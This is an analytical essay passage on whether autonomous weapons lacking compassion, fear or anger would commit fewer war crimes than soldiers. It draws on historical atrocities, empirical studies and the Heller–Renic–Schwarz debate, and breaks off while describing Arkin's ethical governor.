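For *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez followed 476 jail inmates after their release. They had measured how readily each inmate felt guilt or shame by asking how they would react to everyday mistakes and wrongs. Inmates more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in their first year after release. Shame had mixed effects. It led some inmates to blame other people for their problems, and those inmates reoffended more.

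Guilt seems to help because it focuses on the act, which gives people a reason to make amends. But people prone to guilt may differ in other ways, such as having better self-control, and the study could not separate the effects of guilt from those of other traits. The study also covered months of ordinary life, in which people had time to think about what they had done. A rifleman deciding in half a second whether to fire has no such time, so guilt is more likely to affect his conduct on the next patrol.

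### Did most soldiers refuse to fire?

The most famous evidence that soldiers resist killing comes from S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian of the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he wrote that on average no more than 15% of the men in an infantry company fired at the enemy during an engagement, and only about 25% did in the best companies. He thought that ordinary men had a deep and usually unrecognised resistance to killing. The US Army changed its training in response, and Marshall later reported that more than half of its infantry fired in Korea.

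Marshall said his figures came from interviews with whole companies just after they had fought. The historian Roger Spiller examined the evidence in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988) and found nothing to support them. Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no counts of who had fired, and an officer who had accompanied him to many interviews did not remember him asking about it. The number of companies he said he had interviewed rose from about 400 in the book to more than 500 in later accounts. Spiller concluded that Marshall had probably invented the systematic data. Robert Engen, in *Canadians Under Fire* (2009), studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the same war and found little sign of a widespread failure to shoot.

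Some soldiers did not fire, but that is weak evidence of compassion. A soldier may hold fire because he sees no target, is saving ammunition or is too scared to raise his head. Marshall himself blamed much of the failure to fire on fear and isolation, and thought men fired more when they operated a machine gun together.

Marshall's figures still influence the debate. Cushman and colleagues begin their paper by claiming that trained soldiers often miss visible enemies on purpose, citing a book by Dave Grossman that relies heavily on Marshall. Their laboratory results do not depend on that claim and cannot support it.

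### Two refusals

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed between 350 and 500 unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a warrant officer, was flying an observation helicopter overhead with two crewmen, Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn. He saw bodies in a ditch, landed, and argued with Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon was doing much of the killing. Later he saw soldiers advancing on villagers in a bunker. He landed between them and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers. Then he persuaded other helicopter pilots to fly about ten people out. Andreotta climbed into the ditch and brought out a living child. Thompson's angry report to his superiors helped prompt an order to stop the killing.

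Emotion clearly played a part in what Thompson did. He was furious, and he later said that the ditch had reminded him of the Nazis. That comparison is also a moral judgment, so his anger and his principles are hard to separate. His position mattered too. He could see the whole village from the air, and he had armed men beside him. He acted without permission, but he did not have to defy his own platoon because he belonged to an aviation unit, not Calley's company.

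Distress did not always stop soldiers on the ground from killing. At Calley's court martial, witnesses described Private Paul Meadlo crying as he shot villagers on Calley's orders. James Dursi, who was standing nearby and was also upset, disobeyed the order to shoot.

Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged Germans. On 13 July 1942, its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told the men that they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a town in Poland. Close to tears, he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. Others asked to stop after the shooting had begun, or slipped away. Christopher Browning, whose *Ordinary Men* (1992) draws on interrogations of the policemen in the 1960s, estimates that between 10% and 20% of those assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting or stopped.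 The rest kept shooting, and the battalion murdered about 1,500 people that day.

Most of those who had dropped out said the killing had physically disgusted them. Few mentioned a moral objection, though one lieutenant, Heinz Buchmann, had refused in advance to take part in shooting defenceless women and children. The men were talking to prosecutors twenty years later and had reasons to choose their words carefully. Still, disgust is not the same as compassion, and the historian Daniel Goldhagen argues that many of them approved of the murders and merely found the work sickening. Later that summer, the battalion had foreign auxiliaries do much of the shooting, which meant the policemen saw less of it but did not save any victims.

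Trapp's permission made it easier to refuse, but most men did not use it. Stepping forward meant leaving the job to comrades and looking weak in front of them. This kind of shame makes soldiers fire, and it seems to have outweighed pity for most of the battalion.

A soldier who quietly refuses to kill saves the victim only if nobody else takes his place. The policemen who opted out probably saved no one, because enough others were willing to shoot. Thompson did save people, by getting in the way and reporting what he had seen.

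### What makes fighters obey limits?

The ICRC has studied this question twice, first in *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004). Daniel Muñoz-Rojas and Jean-Jacques Frésard drew on interviews with fighters in Bosnia, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo. Most fighters knew that the law protected civilians and agreed that it should. They broke it anyway, because they followed their group, obeyed their leaders and found reasons why the rules did not apply to their enemy. The study concluded that armies should not rely on fighters' consciences. It recommended clear orders, training and punishment, and teaching the law as a set of rules instead of appealing to fighters' values.

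*The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), by Fiona Terry and Brian McQuinn, revised that last piece of advice. The researchers studied the Australian and Philippine armies as well as armed groups in Colombia, Mali and South Sudan. They found that the law has more effect when fighters connect it to values they already hold. A fighter who thinks "we are not the kind of people who do this" may hold back even when no officer is watching. Comrades could strengthen or undermine that attitude, sometimes more than formal orders did.

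Both studies emphasise the group's influence more than compassion, although the later one gives more weight to pride and shame. Fighters don't always know why they held back, so neither study can measure how much each cause contributes to restraint. But if restraint comes mostly from orders and training, a machine's lack of compassion would matter less than its critics suggest. A machine also would not need pride to keep following a rule when nobody was watching.

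### The compassion argument

Opponents of autonomous weapons have put the case for compassion in several ways. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Soldiers sometimes hold their fire because they recognise the person in front of them as a fellow human being.
2. Some of the people they spare would have died if only rules and orders had protected them.
3. A machine cannot feel compassion, and nothing else in it would spare the same people.
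4. Sparing them is good overall.
5. So replacing soldiers with machines loses something valuable, and better aim or calmer judgment may not make up for it.

In a passage that Heller quotes, Human Rights Watch grants that autonomous weapons would not act from fear or anger but objects that they would lack compassion, "a key safeguard against the killing of civilians". The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus is more concerned with enemy soldiers. He argues that someone must keep the freedom not to pull the trigger, because the enemy is still a human being with one life to live. In its *Position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021), the ICRC similarly objects that these weapons remove the possibility of restraint, that is, of people deciding not to use force even when it would be lawful.

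Human Rights Watch wants fewer civilian deaths, so software that spared the same civilians would answer its concern about compassion. Leveringhaus and the ICRC want a person to be free to decide, which no variable in the software can provide. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) also describes an objection based on dignity, that how people die matters as well as whether they die.

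### The naked soldier

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer collected accounts from soldiers who had an easy and lawful shot and did not want to take it. Philosophers call this the case of the "naked soldier", after an episode in Robert Graves's memoir of the First World War. Graves saw a German taking a bath behind the lines, about 700 yards away, and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. He handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot and killed the German.

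Other soldiers in Walzer's collection did hold their fire. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, did not shoot a man running along a trench holding up his trousers, because he looked like "a fellow-creature" and not a Fascist. Orwell admitted that he was also a poor shot and was mainly thinking about getting back to his own trench.

Heller focuses on an incident at Anzio in Italy during the Second World War. British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had not noticed that he was exposed to their fire. They discussed whether to kill him and decided to scare him away. Their sergeant told them they should have killed the man, because his friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were.

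None of these men was in a firefight. They had time to look at an enemy who was not threatening them at that moment, and they noticed something ordinary about him. Compassion probably restrains soldiers most in these conditions.

### Heller's replies

Heller first rejects roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro's claim that the law itself requires compassion. On the usual reading of the law, the sunbather at Anzio and the army cook in the sniper's scope were equally lawful targets, and Leveringhaus accepts that this kind of mercy is not a duty. Heller's reply therefore refutes the legal argument but not the ethical one.

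He next replies that compassion matters little at a distance. A bombardier at 25,000 feet cannot see anyone's face, and neither can a crew firing a rocket at a target 50 miles away. This fits Cushman and colleagues' suggestion about bomb-release buttons. Heller also cites drone operators, who he says see people as smudges on a screen. That example is weaker because drone crews sometimes watch one man for days and see him with his family. How much compassion an army loses depends on whom the machine replaces. Replacing an artillery crew removes very little, but an armed quadcopter hunting people through trenches replaces infantry, who see their victims up close.

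Heller also argues that compassion cannot prevent mistakes. He cites Gregory McNeal's estimate that 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification, and Larry Lewis's figure of 50% for Afghanistan. A soldier who mistakes a farmer for a bomber will not spare him for being a farmer. But reluctance to kill might still help by making a soldier look again before he fires. Nobody has measured how often that happens in war, and the air-cannon experiment suggests that fear can easily have the opposite effect.

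Heller argues that soldiers' deliberate killings of civilians far outnumber their acts of mercy. The Early Warning Project, which tracks mass killing, listed 20 places where armed groups were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. Heller is probably right, but many of those killings follow from a policy, and a government with such a policy could use machines to carry it out too.

He argues that mercy toward enemy fighters is rare, citing a figure from Vietnam that about 90% of soldiers shoot at the enemy in combat. That figure doesn't measure how rare mercy is, because a soldier may fire in every battle and still spare a man in a bath. We would need to count the times when soldiers had an easy shot at someone harmless, and no army records those.

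Heller's most serious reply is that mercy can lead to deaths later. The German at Anzio might have gone on to kill British soldiers, shoot prisoners or murder Jews. If enough soldiers spared their enemies, a country defending itself could lose the war.

A spared soldier may go on to kill someone, but rough arithmetic suggests that killing a harmless-looking enemy doesn't usually save lives overall. If each soldier who dies in battle has one killer, and two armies of equal size each lose a tenth of their soldiers, then the average soldier kills about a tenth of one enemy in the whole war. Sparing a soldier at random therefore saves one life now and leads, on average, to far less than one death on the other side later. This leaves out civilian victims, the effect of a longer war, and what the spared man knows, which was what worried the sergeant at Anzio. A country under attack may also reasonably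 care more about its own soldiers than about the invader's.

Heller accepts that mercy does little military harm as long as it is rare, and his own evidence suggests that it is. Arguing that mercy is too rare to count in favour of human soldiers therefore also implies that it is too rare to lose them a war.

### The critics' answers

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, two scholars of the ethics of war, reply that Heller has misread his opponents. They deny that anyone's case depends on soldiers being mostly good. For them, the important difference is that a soldier understands what killing a person means, while a machine does not understand the value of a life or the horror of a violent death.

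Schwarz and Renic also dispute Heller's claim that the decision to kill still belongs to humans because the weapon only carries out targeting rules that people wrote. They answer that programming a system whose exact targets nobody can know is different from deciding, in the moment, to kill someone. The ICRC supports them on this point, because the user of such a weapon may not know who or what it will hit. Even a kind programmer cannot take pity on a particular person, such as a man in a bath, if she never sees him.

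They also object that Heller compares real soldiers with an ideal machine. They point to Project Maven, an American system that uses AI to nominate targets. People still have to approve the targets, but the work can become so mechanical that one person signs off as many as 80 in an hour. That is an average of 45 seconds each, which is hardly enough time for compassion. The example is a good reason to distrust human oversight that is only nominal, but it is less useful as evidence that human control keeps compassion in war.

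Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that Schwarz and Renic never explain why a machine's ignorance of the value of life would lead to more violence. He asks what the moral objection to using autonomous weapons would be if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. He says he would join the campaign against them if they could not obey the law better than soldiers can, and thinks his critics have named no result that would change their minds.

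He has a point, at least where the argument is about how many people die. Schwarz and Renic predict that autonomous weapons will make war more brutal, and evidence could show that they are wrong. But they also think that a machine has no place making such decisions, however well it performs, and data on civilian deaths cannot settle that disagreement.

### What compliance would lose

Losing compassion seems to matter little for obeying the laws of war in most situations. The law already forbids shooting civilians, prisoners and the wounded, so a weapon that recognised them and followed its rules would spare them even without pity. Compassion helps soldiers obey when they are tempted not to, which matters less for a machine without anger.

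The hard part is recognizing surrender. Heller thinks people mostly surrender through visible signs, such as raised hands or a white flag. The ICRC argues that people surrender and react to wounds in too many different ways to fit a standard target profile. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it warns that weapons aimed at people could even violate the ban on giving "no quarter", which means refusing to let an enemy surrender. It wants a treaty to prohibit weapons that a person's presence or approach can trigger. A soldier might notice that a man crawling out of a wrecked vehicle is trying to give up, even if he makes none of the usual signs. Compassion may help the soldier notice, but he mainly needs to understand what the man is doing. Adding a compassion variable to a machine that lacked this understanding would not provide it.

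Unlawful orders are the other exception. Heller points out that programmers could build a weapon to refuse attacks on anyone it identifies as a civilian, and that soldiers obey criminal orders far more often than they refuse them. Józefów supports his point, since at least four in five of the men assigned to shoot there kept shooting. But a weapon that only checks its own targets would not have intervened at My Lai as Thompson did. He came from outside the unit, saw that other people were committing a crime and risked his life to stop them.

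### What restraint beyond the law would lose

The loss is more certain when soldiers spare lawful targets, because the law would not require a machine to do the same. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target it found would have killed the sunbather at Anzio. Leveringhaus and the ICRC are right about that. We don't know how many people soldiers spare in this way, because the evidence is mostly memoirs, and people are more likely to write about sparing someone than about shooting him.

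Machines could also spare some people whom soldiers would kill. Waiting for a surrender doesn't put a machine's owner at risk, so the owner could order it to wait longer than a soldier would dare. Heller suggests that accurate weapons might disable enemy fighters by hitting an arm or a leg, although the law does not require this. That would avoid his worry about mercy, because a badly wounded fighter usually cannot go back to the fight. But commanders who want the enemy dead would have no reason to choose these settings.

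The rule never to fire on anyone who is not visibly armed would spare the army cook. It would also have saved Graves's bather, because Graves's sergeant would have had to obey it too. But it might not have saved Orwell's man, who could well have been carrying a rifle, and nobody drafting rules of engagement would think to exempt a soldier holding up his trousers.

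## Would a weapon that cannot panic or take revenge commit fewer crimes?

Arkin and Heller accept that a machine cannot pity anyone. They still think armies could obey the laws of war better with machines, because a machine cannot panic or hate anyone either. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Fear, anger and the wish for revenge cause many of the violations that soldiers commit.
2. Machines have no emotions.
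3. Machines can match soldiers, or eventually will, in the other abilities that the laws of war demand, such as telling a fighter from a civilian.
4. So armies that replace soldiers with machines will break the laws of war less often.

Critics of autonomous weapons rarely deny that machines lack emotions. In a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, the South African human rights lawyer Christof Heyns recommended that states suspend work on these weapons, but he granted that they typically "would not act out of revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear". He added that they would not torture anyone unless programmed to, and that robots do not rape. He worried more about their lack of qualities such as common sense and an understanding of what people intend.

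A programmer could still make an unfeeling weapon behave like a frightened soldier, as with the sentry gun that needs less evidence before firing once it is damaged. If nobody does this, the argument depends on how much of the killing comes from emotion and on whether machines can do the rest of a soldier's job.

### Heller's wider case against soldiers

Emotion is only one of five weaknesses Heller finds in soldiers. The others are biased thinking, physical limits such as exhaustion, combat conditions such as noise and heat, and pressure to agree with the group. His case for machines could therefore hold even if fear and anger cause few deaths.

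Some of his evidence comes from people who were in no danger. In one set of experiments, operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system watched aircraft on a screen and judged whether each was hostile. Misleading information fooled them more often when it came early, because they stuck to their first impression. In another set, students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to mistake a harmless object for a gun.

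In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had tentatively taken the plane for an attacker and kept to that view, although the possibility that it was civilian came up more than once. The ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew believed it was descending. Arkin uses the disaster to show how people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe. The Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the mistake came from bias and how much from fear.

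Heller wants people to make the important decisions earlier. Someone who programs and tests a weapon before a battle has time to think and is not under fire. There is good evidence that earlier decisions help. CNA (2018), a US military research organisation, describes how the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed its methods from 2009. Troops studied normal daily life in an area before operating there, and commanders placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for air strikes. The force then caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to its missions. But these were human soldiers, so armies can get some of the benefit Heller expects from machines without using autonomous weapons.

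A weapon that decides calmly poses a different danger, because a programmer's mistake goes into every copy of it, whereas a soldier who misreads a situation kills people in one place.

Heller opens his article by saying it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply better than soldiers, but he ends with the weaker claim that this is difficult to rule out.

### How many deaths does emotion cause?

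Nobody has counted the civilians whom soldiers killed out of fear or anger. The army surveys link anger to lesser misconduct such as kicking, and the shooting experiments suggest that fear can lower the threshold for firing, but neither shows what share of civilian deaths these emotions caused. The closest figures are estimates of how often troops attacked someone they had misidentified.

Heller's figure of 70% for civilian deaths from misidentification comes from *Guest Post*, law professor Gregory McNeal's summary of his research for the website Lawfare, but McNeal's figure is much narrower. It covers only operations that US Central Command planned in advance, using the military's formal method for estimating civilian harm. Fewer than 1% of these operations harmed civilians. Among those that did, troops had misidentified the target in 70% of cases, a weapon had malfunctioned in 22%, and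 commanders had knowingly accepted the harm as proportionate in 8%.

The 70% is a share of incidents, not of deaths. It also leaves out the air strikes that troops call in under fire, where fear should matter most. In a planned strike, staff officers have time to check the target and are usually in no danger, so if anything, the figure measures how often calm people make mistakes. The research is also old. Opinio Juris' *Greg McNeal on Collateral Damage and Targeted Killing* announced the paper in November 2011, before the air war against Islamic State.

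In a broader estimate for CNA, Larry Lewis found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties, dead and wounded, that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. Collateral damage, in which an attack on a real target also hit civilians nearby, was about as common a cause.

One of his cases shows how hard it is to separate fear from ordinary error. On 15 May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people who seemed to be digging on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for the previous week, sometimes from near that spot. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a slung weapon. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four others, aged between 6 and 17, who had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

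The soldiers may well have been afraid. But a week of daily attacks was also evidence that the next group on the ridge was hostile, and even a calm observer would have taken the attacks into account. Software that learned from the same attacks could have made the same mistake.

Both estimates cover only US forces, who did a small part of the killing. The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 77% of civilian deaths in 2011 to insurgents and 14% to the government and its foreign allies. Insurgents killed many of their victims with roadside bombs, planted without knowing who would come along. If misidentification caused half of the deaths attributed to the government and its allies, and fear caused every one of those mistakes, then fear on that side accounted for about 7% of the year's civilian deaths. This figure is very rough, because it applies a share of the civilian casualties caused by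 US forces to deaths caused by several armies. But an army can change only its own conduct, so Lewis's estimate of half matters more than the 7% to an American general choosing weapons.

A weapon that never panicked could save many lives while barely changing the number of war crimes. As CNA points out, only intentional acts and serious negligence count as war crimes, so most honest mistakes do not.

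Revenge is different, because killing a civilian in revenge is murder. On 19 November 2005, a roadside bomb killed a US Marine in Haditha, Iraq. Over the next few hours, other Marines killed 24 Iraqi civilians, including women and children in their homes. Critics called the killings revenge, while the Marines said they had been clearing houses of attackers. On either account, a machine would not have cared that the Marine was dead, so it would have had no motive for revenge. But misidentification figures don't count deliberate killings, so we can't use them to estimate how many deaths revenge causes.

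### When every report is wrong

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake that steadier nerves might not have prevented. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

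Ramos doesn't blame panic, though he remembers unease in his squad leaders' voices and his men must have been exhausted after twenty hours of fighting. His three kinds of report all agreed, and a machine with only those reports would probably have fired too. He thinks software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. That benefit comes from better information, and a human commander could use the same software.

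Ramos uses his own error to argue that people should keep the decision to kill in close combat, because streets are much harder to read than the sky or the open sea. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out which by considering what the child might be trying to do, while software compares an image with patterns it has learned.

Heller answers a similar example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs towards her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier could recognise her fear and see that the children are playing. Heller imagines the soldier as a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die, and who might well shoot. Heller concedes that machines will struggle with such scenes too, so the example weakens the case for soldiers without showing that a machine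 would do better.

Machines make mistakes even without emotions. On 2 April 2003, a Patriot system in Iraq misclassified a US Navy jet returning from a mission as a ballistic missile. According to CNA, the operator ordered the firing units into operating mode without checking the track, and seconds later the system automatically fired a missile that killed the pilot.

Machines can also improve quickly. In 2018, CNA cited a study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as conventional ones. They obeyed the rules of the road and were never at fault, but they did not anticipate bad human drivers. Waymo has since found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That supports Heller's view that machines will improve faster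 than people. War is a harder test because enemies may disguise themselves to trick the machine.

### Killing as policy

Political scientists often explain the killing of civilians by what leaders want. In *Final Solutions* (2004), Benjamin Valentino argues that leaders choose mass killing to reach their most important goals, usually after other methods have failed or come to seem impractical. He found that it takes surprisingly few killers and little active support from the public. In a study of wars between 1945 and 2000, Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay found that governments were much more likely to kill civilians on a huge scale when they faced guerrillas with strong popular support, who are harder to find than the villagers who feed them.

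Alexander Downes, in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), gives two main reasons why states attack civilians. Some grow desperate to win a long and destructive war, or to win it with fewer losses of their own. Others want to seize land and remove the people living on it. Democracies attack civilians too. In March 1945, American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed around 100,000 people. The aircrews did not need to be angry with anyone in the city, because their commanders had chosen the target.

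Some leaders who order massacres are frightened or full of hate, and replacing soldiers with robots doesn't change that. Using robots might weaken one of the motives Downes describes, since a state that loses machines instead of soldiers has less reason to attack civilians to save its own troops. But the enemy might then attack that state's civilians, because destroying its machines hurts that state so little.

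Some violence falls between policy and private crime because commanders tolerate it but never order it. Elisabeth Wood, who studies sexual violence in war, calls this "practice." She found that rape is common in some armed groups and rare in others. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka killed many civilians but seldom raped them, which Wood attributes largely to strict discipline. Commanders can therefore suppress some crimes without changing what their fighters feel. Replacing fighters with machines would also prevent some of these crimes because, as Heyns noted, machines do not rape.

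### The case against dispassion

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz use organised killing of this kind to argue against autonomous weapons. They accept that rage, fear and hatred have led soldiers to murder innocent people. But they think supporters of these weapons consider only crimes of passion, and so miss "the cold, dispassionate misconduct of human systems".

Their first example is the Second Boer War (1899–1902), in which Britain fought Boer guerrillas in South Africa. The British commander, Lord Kitchener, organised drives across the country like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. His troops also cleared the land of anything that could sustain the guerrillas, including women and children. They put the families in camps, where more than 40,000 Boer and Black civilians died, mostly of disease.

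Prisoners in the Nazi camps had to wear coloured triangles that marked their category. Renic and Schwarz use this example to show how far classification can obscure the individual, but they do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide.

Their third case is Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, had run the Ford Motor Company and wanted to manage the war by numbers. The main number was the body count, which rewarded units for killing as many suspected enemies as possible. In Operation Speedy Express, which began in late 1968, the US 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters but captured only 748 weapons. Many of the dead were almost certainly civilians.

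Renic and Schwarz use the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people take part in such systems. Kelman argued that people's usual reluctance to kill weakens when an authority approves the killing, when the work becomes routine and when the victims no longer seem human. Renic and Schwarz think autonomy strengthens all three effects. Operators tend to defer to a computer's recommendation, and they get few chances to stop and ask whether an attack is right. The software reduces a person to a set of measurements and a percentage, such as the probability that he is an enemy. Renic and Schwarz think this devalues the target by making him an object to sort, and nothing particular about his life can count in his favour.

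The history shows convincingly that atrocities do not require rage, but it is weaker evidence that emotion was absent. Hatred of Jews drove Nazi policy, and many of the American soldiers who produced body counts had lost friends. Kelman thought hostility played a substantial part in mass killing, though he did not consider it the main cause. These crimes seem to have combined an impersonal system with the strong feelings of some of the people in it, and removing feelings from the weapon would leave that system in place.

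The claim about devaluing targets needs better evidence than analogy. Soldiers also sort people into categories, and a uniform is meant to make someone a target whoever he is. Renic and Schwarz quote an American intelligence source who said that analysts came to see a hunted man as just a "selector", an identifier such as a phone number. The account is disturbing, but those analysts were people working with ordinary databases. To test whether autonomy makes things worse, researchers could follow similar units with and without autonomous weapons and see whether those with them gradually accepted weaker evidence before attacking.

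Systems can also protect civilians. In Iraq around 2005, according to McNeal, planners needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or higher for a strike they expected to cause 30 or more civilian casualties. In Afghanistan around 2010, they needed it if they expected even one. This change to the rules of engagement didn't require pilots to become kinder. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that systems can restrain, and they mainly criticize what they call "intensified systematization", in which calculation and classification in the service of killing come to dominate. But they have no clear test for when an army has reached that point.

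### Is it the fault of those who give the orders?

Supporters of autonomous weapons can answer that McNamara chose the body count and Kitchener chose the drives. The philosopher Deane Baker argues that autonomous weapons reflect the intent of the people who use them. Heller likewise says that when such a weapon kills, "a human has decided to kill".

Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete. Engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing out every response, so a weapon may do things that nobody chose. It also has to make mistakes to improve, and in war those mistakes kill people. This argument is strong for cases where a weapon misfires or hits the wrong person, but much weaker for cases where a commander orders it to kill civilians and it does.

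Even if the people in charge are to blame for crimes, the argument that machines will commit fewer of them still depends on armies giving machines orders at least as lawful as those they give soldiers. An obedient machine would be ideal for a government that wanted to empty a province of its people. Heller suggests programming weapons to refuse attacks on civilians, but such a government would not install that program. Most soldiers obey criminal orders, but a few refuse. If Valentino is right that mass killing needs few willing killers, those refusals seldom stop it, but a government with machines would need even fewer willing killers.

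Autonomous weapons might make it easier to punish whoever gave the order. Heller thinks it hard to imagine someone deliberately using one for a war crime without leaving a trace in its software. He also cites an international court's ruling that prosecutors can convict a commander without naming the subordinate who committed the crime, as long as they show that the subordinate belonged to a unit under the commander's control. Both points assume that someone can get the evidence. A government that ordered the killing will not hand over the software, and a drone that blows itself up destroys much of its record.

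### What remotely piloted drones show

No army has yet fought a war with emotionless weapons, but several have fought with drones whose pilots sit far from the people they attack. The pilots still have emotions, but distance mainly removes the danger of being killed by the people they target, so drones are a partial test of what happens when soldiers have less to fear.

American drone crews kept misidentifying people. On 21 February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched a small convoy in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, for about three and a half hours while a US team on the ground expected an attack. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and moved about 12 kilometres away from the team. Analysts watching the same video told the crew that children were present, but according to CNA the ground force never learned this. The crew described the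 convoy in more threatening terms than the analysts had. Helicopters then fired on it, causing 23 civilian casualties.

The Predator crew had nothing to fear for themselves, though they may have been afraid for the team. The same could be true of those who carried out the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at the airport. US forces expected another bomb and attacked a car, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Heller notes that the general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias, the habit of giving more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes.

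These cases could be exceptions, but Lewis and Sarah Holewinski reported in 2013 that drone strikes in Afghanistan were about ten times as likely, per engagement, to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. They used classified data from about a year of the war, and the two kinds of aircraft may have had different missions. Holewinski thought jet pilots were better trained to protect civilians, and if so, training mattered more than the drone operators' safety from attack.

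Distance may also change whom leaders decide to kill. Renic and Schwarz argue that the United States first justified its drone programme as a way to reach senior terrorists, and that its standards fell as the killing became routine. They quote Barack Obama as saying that the machinery "started becoming too easy", so he had to impose reforms. The decline supports their argument, though the reforms support the reply that leaders can also tighten standards.

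The most alarming evidence comes from Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro river from Russian-held territory. In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian forces had been attacking civilians there with small drones since July 2024. Pilots watched their targets through live video and attacked people on foot and in vehicles, as well as ambulances. The attacks had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds more along over 100 kilometres of the river's right bank. Telegram channels published footage of the attacks, some with threats telling residents to leave.

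The commission concluded that Russian forces had planned and organised the attacks to spread terror, and that the attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. In October 2025 it extended its findings to parts of two neighbouring provinces, covering more than 300 kilometres in all. It also added the crime of forcible transfer, because the attacks had driven people from their homes. Russia denies targeting civilians.

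Panic cannot explain months of attacks on civilians in Kherson. A woman walking to a shop is no threat to a drone pilot across the river, who can see what she is doing. The attacks therefore refute the idea that soldiers will spare civilians once they no longer have to fear them. They also count against relying on compassion, since a close view of the victims did not stop these pilots.

The drone attacks in Kherson don't show that removing fear makes people crueller. Nobody knows how Russian infantry would have treated people on the same streets, and the pilots were not entirely safe, because Ukrainian forces hunt drone crews. The attacks also don't show what would happen without anger, since some of the pilots may have hated the people they attacked. An autonomous drone would feel no hatred, but if its operators set it to attack anything that moved on a certain road, it would kill the same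 people without tiring of it.

### Which violations would disappear?

A lower rate of violations would not guarantee a lower total. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons. Voters tolerate wars more easily when few of their own soldiers and few foreign civilians die, so weapons that reduce both kinds of deaths could lead democracies to fight more often. Heyns likewise warned in a report to the United Nations that total casualties might rise even if each conflict caused fewer. Heller replies that the same objection applies to any weapon that protects soldiers or spares civilians, including sniper rifles.

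In any one war, much depends on who uses the weapons. An army trying to spare civilians would probably commit fewer violations with machines that cannot panic or take revenge, provided that they recognise civilians at least as well as its soldiers do. But the machines would also be more obedient than soldiers if an army were trying to kill civilians. The table sorts violations by main cause, although one shooting can have several.

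| Main cause | Example | What removing emotion from the weapon does |
|---|---|---|
| Panic | A frightened soldier fires on a car that has missed a stop sign | Prevents shots that come from fear, unless programmers tell the weapon to protect itself in the same way. This saves lives, but few of these shootings are crimes. |
| Revenge | Troops kill villagers after a bomb kills one of their own | Removes the motive from whatever does the shooting. A vengeful commander can still order the attack. |
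| Mistake | Ramos acts on three reports that are all wrong | Helps only where fear or anger distorted the judgment. Bad information and false expectations remain, and the software adds errors of its own. |
| Policy | Russian forces attack civilians in Kherson to spread terror | Leaves the order unchanged and removes anyone who might refuse to carry it out. |

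## How does an ethical governor enforce the laws of war without emotion?

Ronald Arkin designed the ethical governor to stop a robot without emotions from attacking the wrong people. The software sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out. Arkin named it after the governor that James Watt used to stop steam engines from running too fast. The US Army Research Office funded the work, and Arkin's group tested a prototype on a simulated drone.

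### From a proposed attack to a shot

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, set out the procedure in about two dozen lines. It runs only while commanders have authorised lethal force, the mission has a military need for it and someone has accepted responsibility. The steps then come in a fixed order:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor collects evidence. It turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into short statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
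3. It checks whether the robot is certain enough about what the target is.
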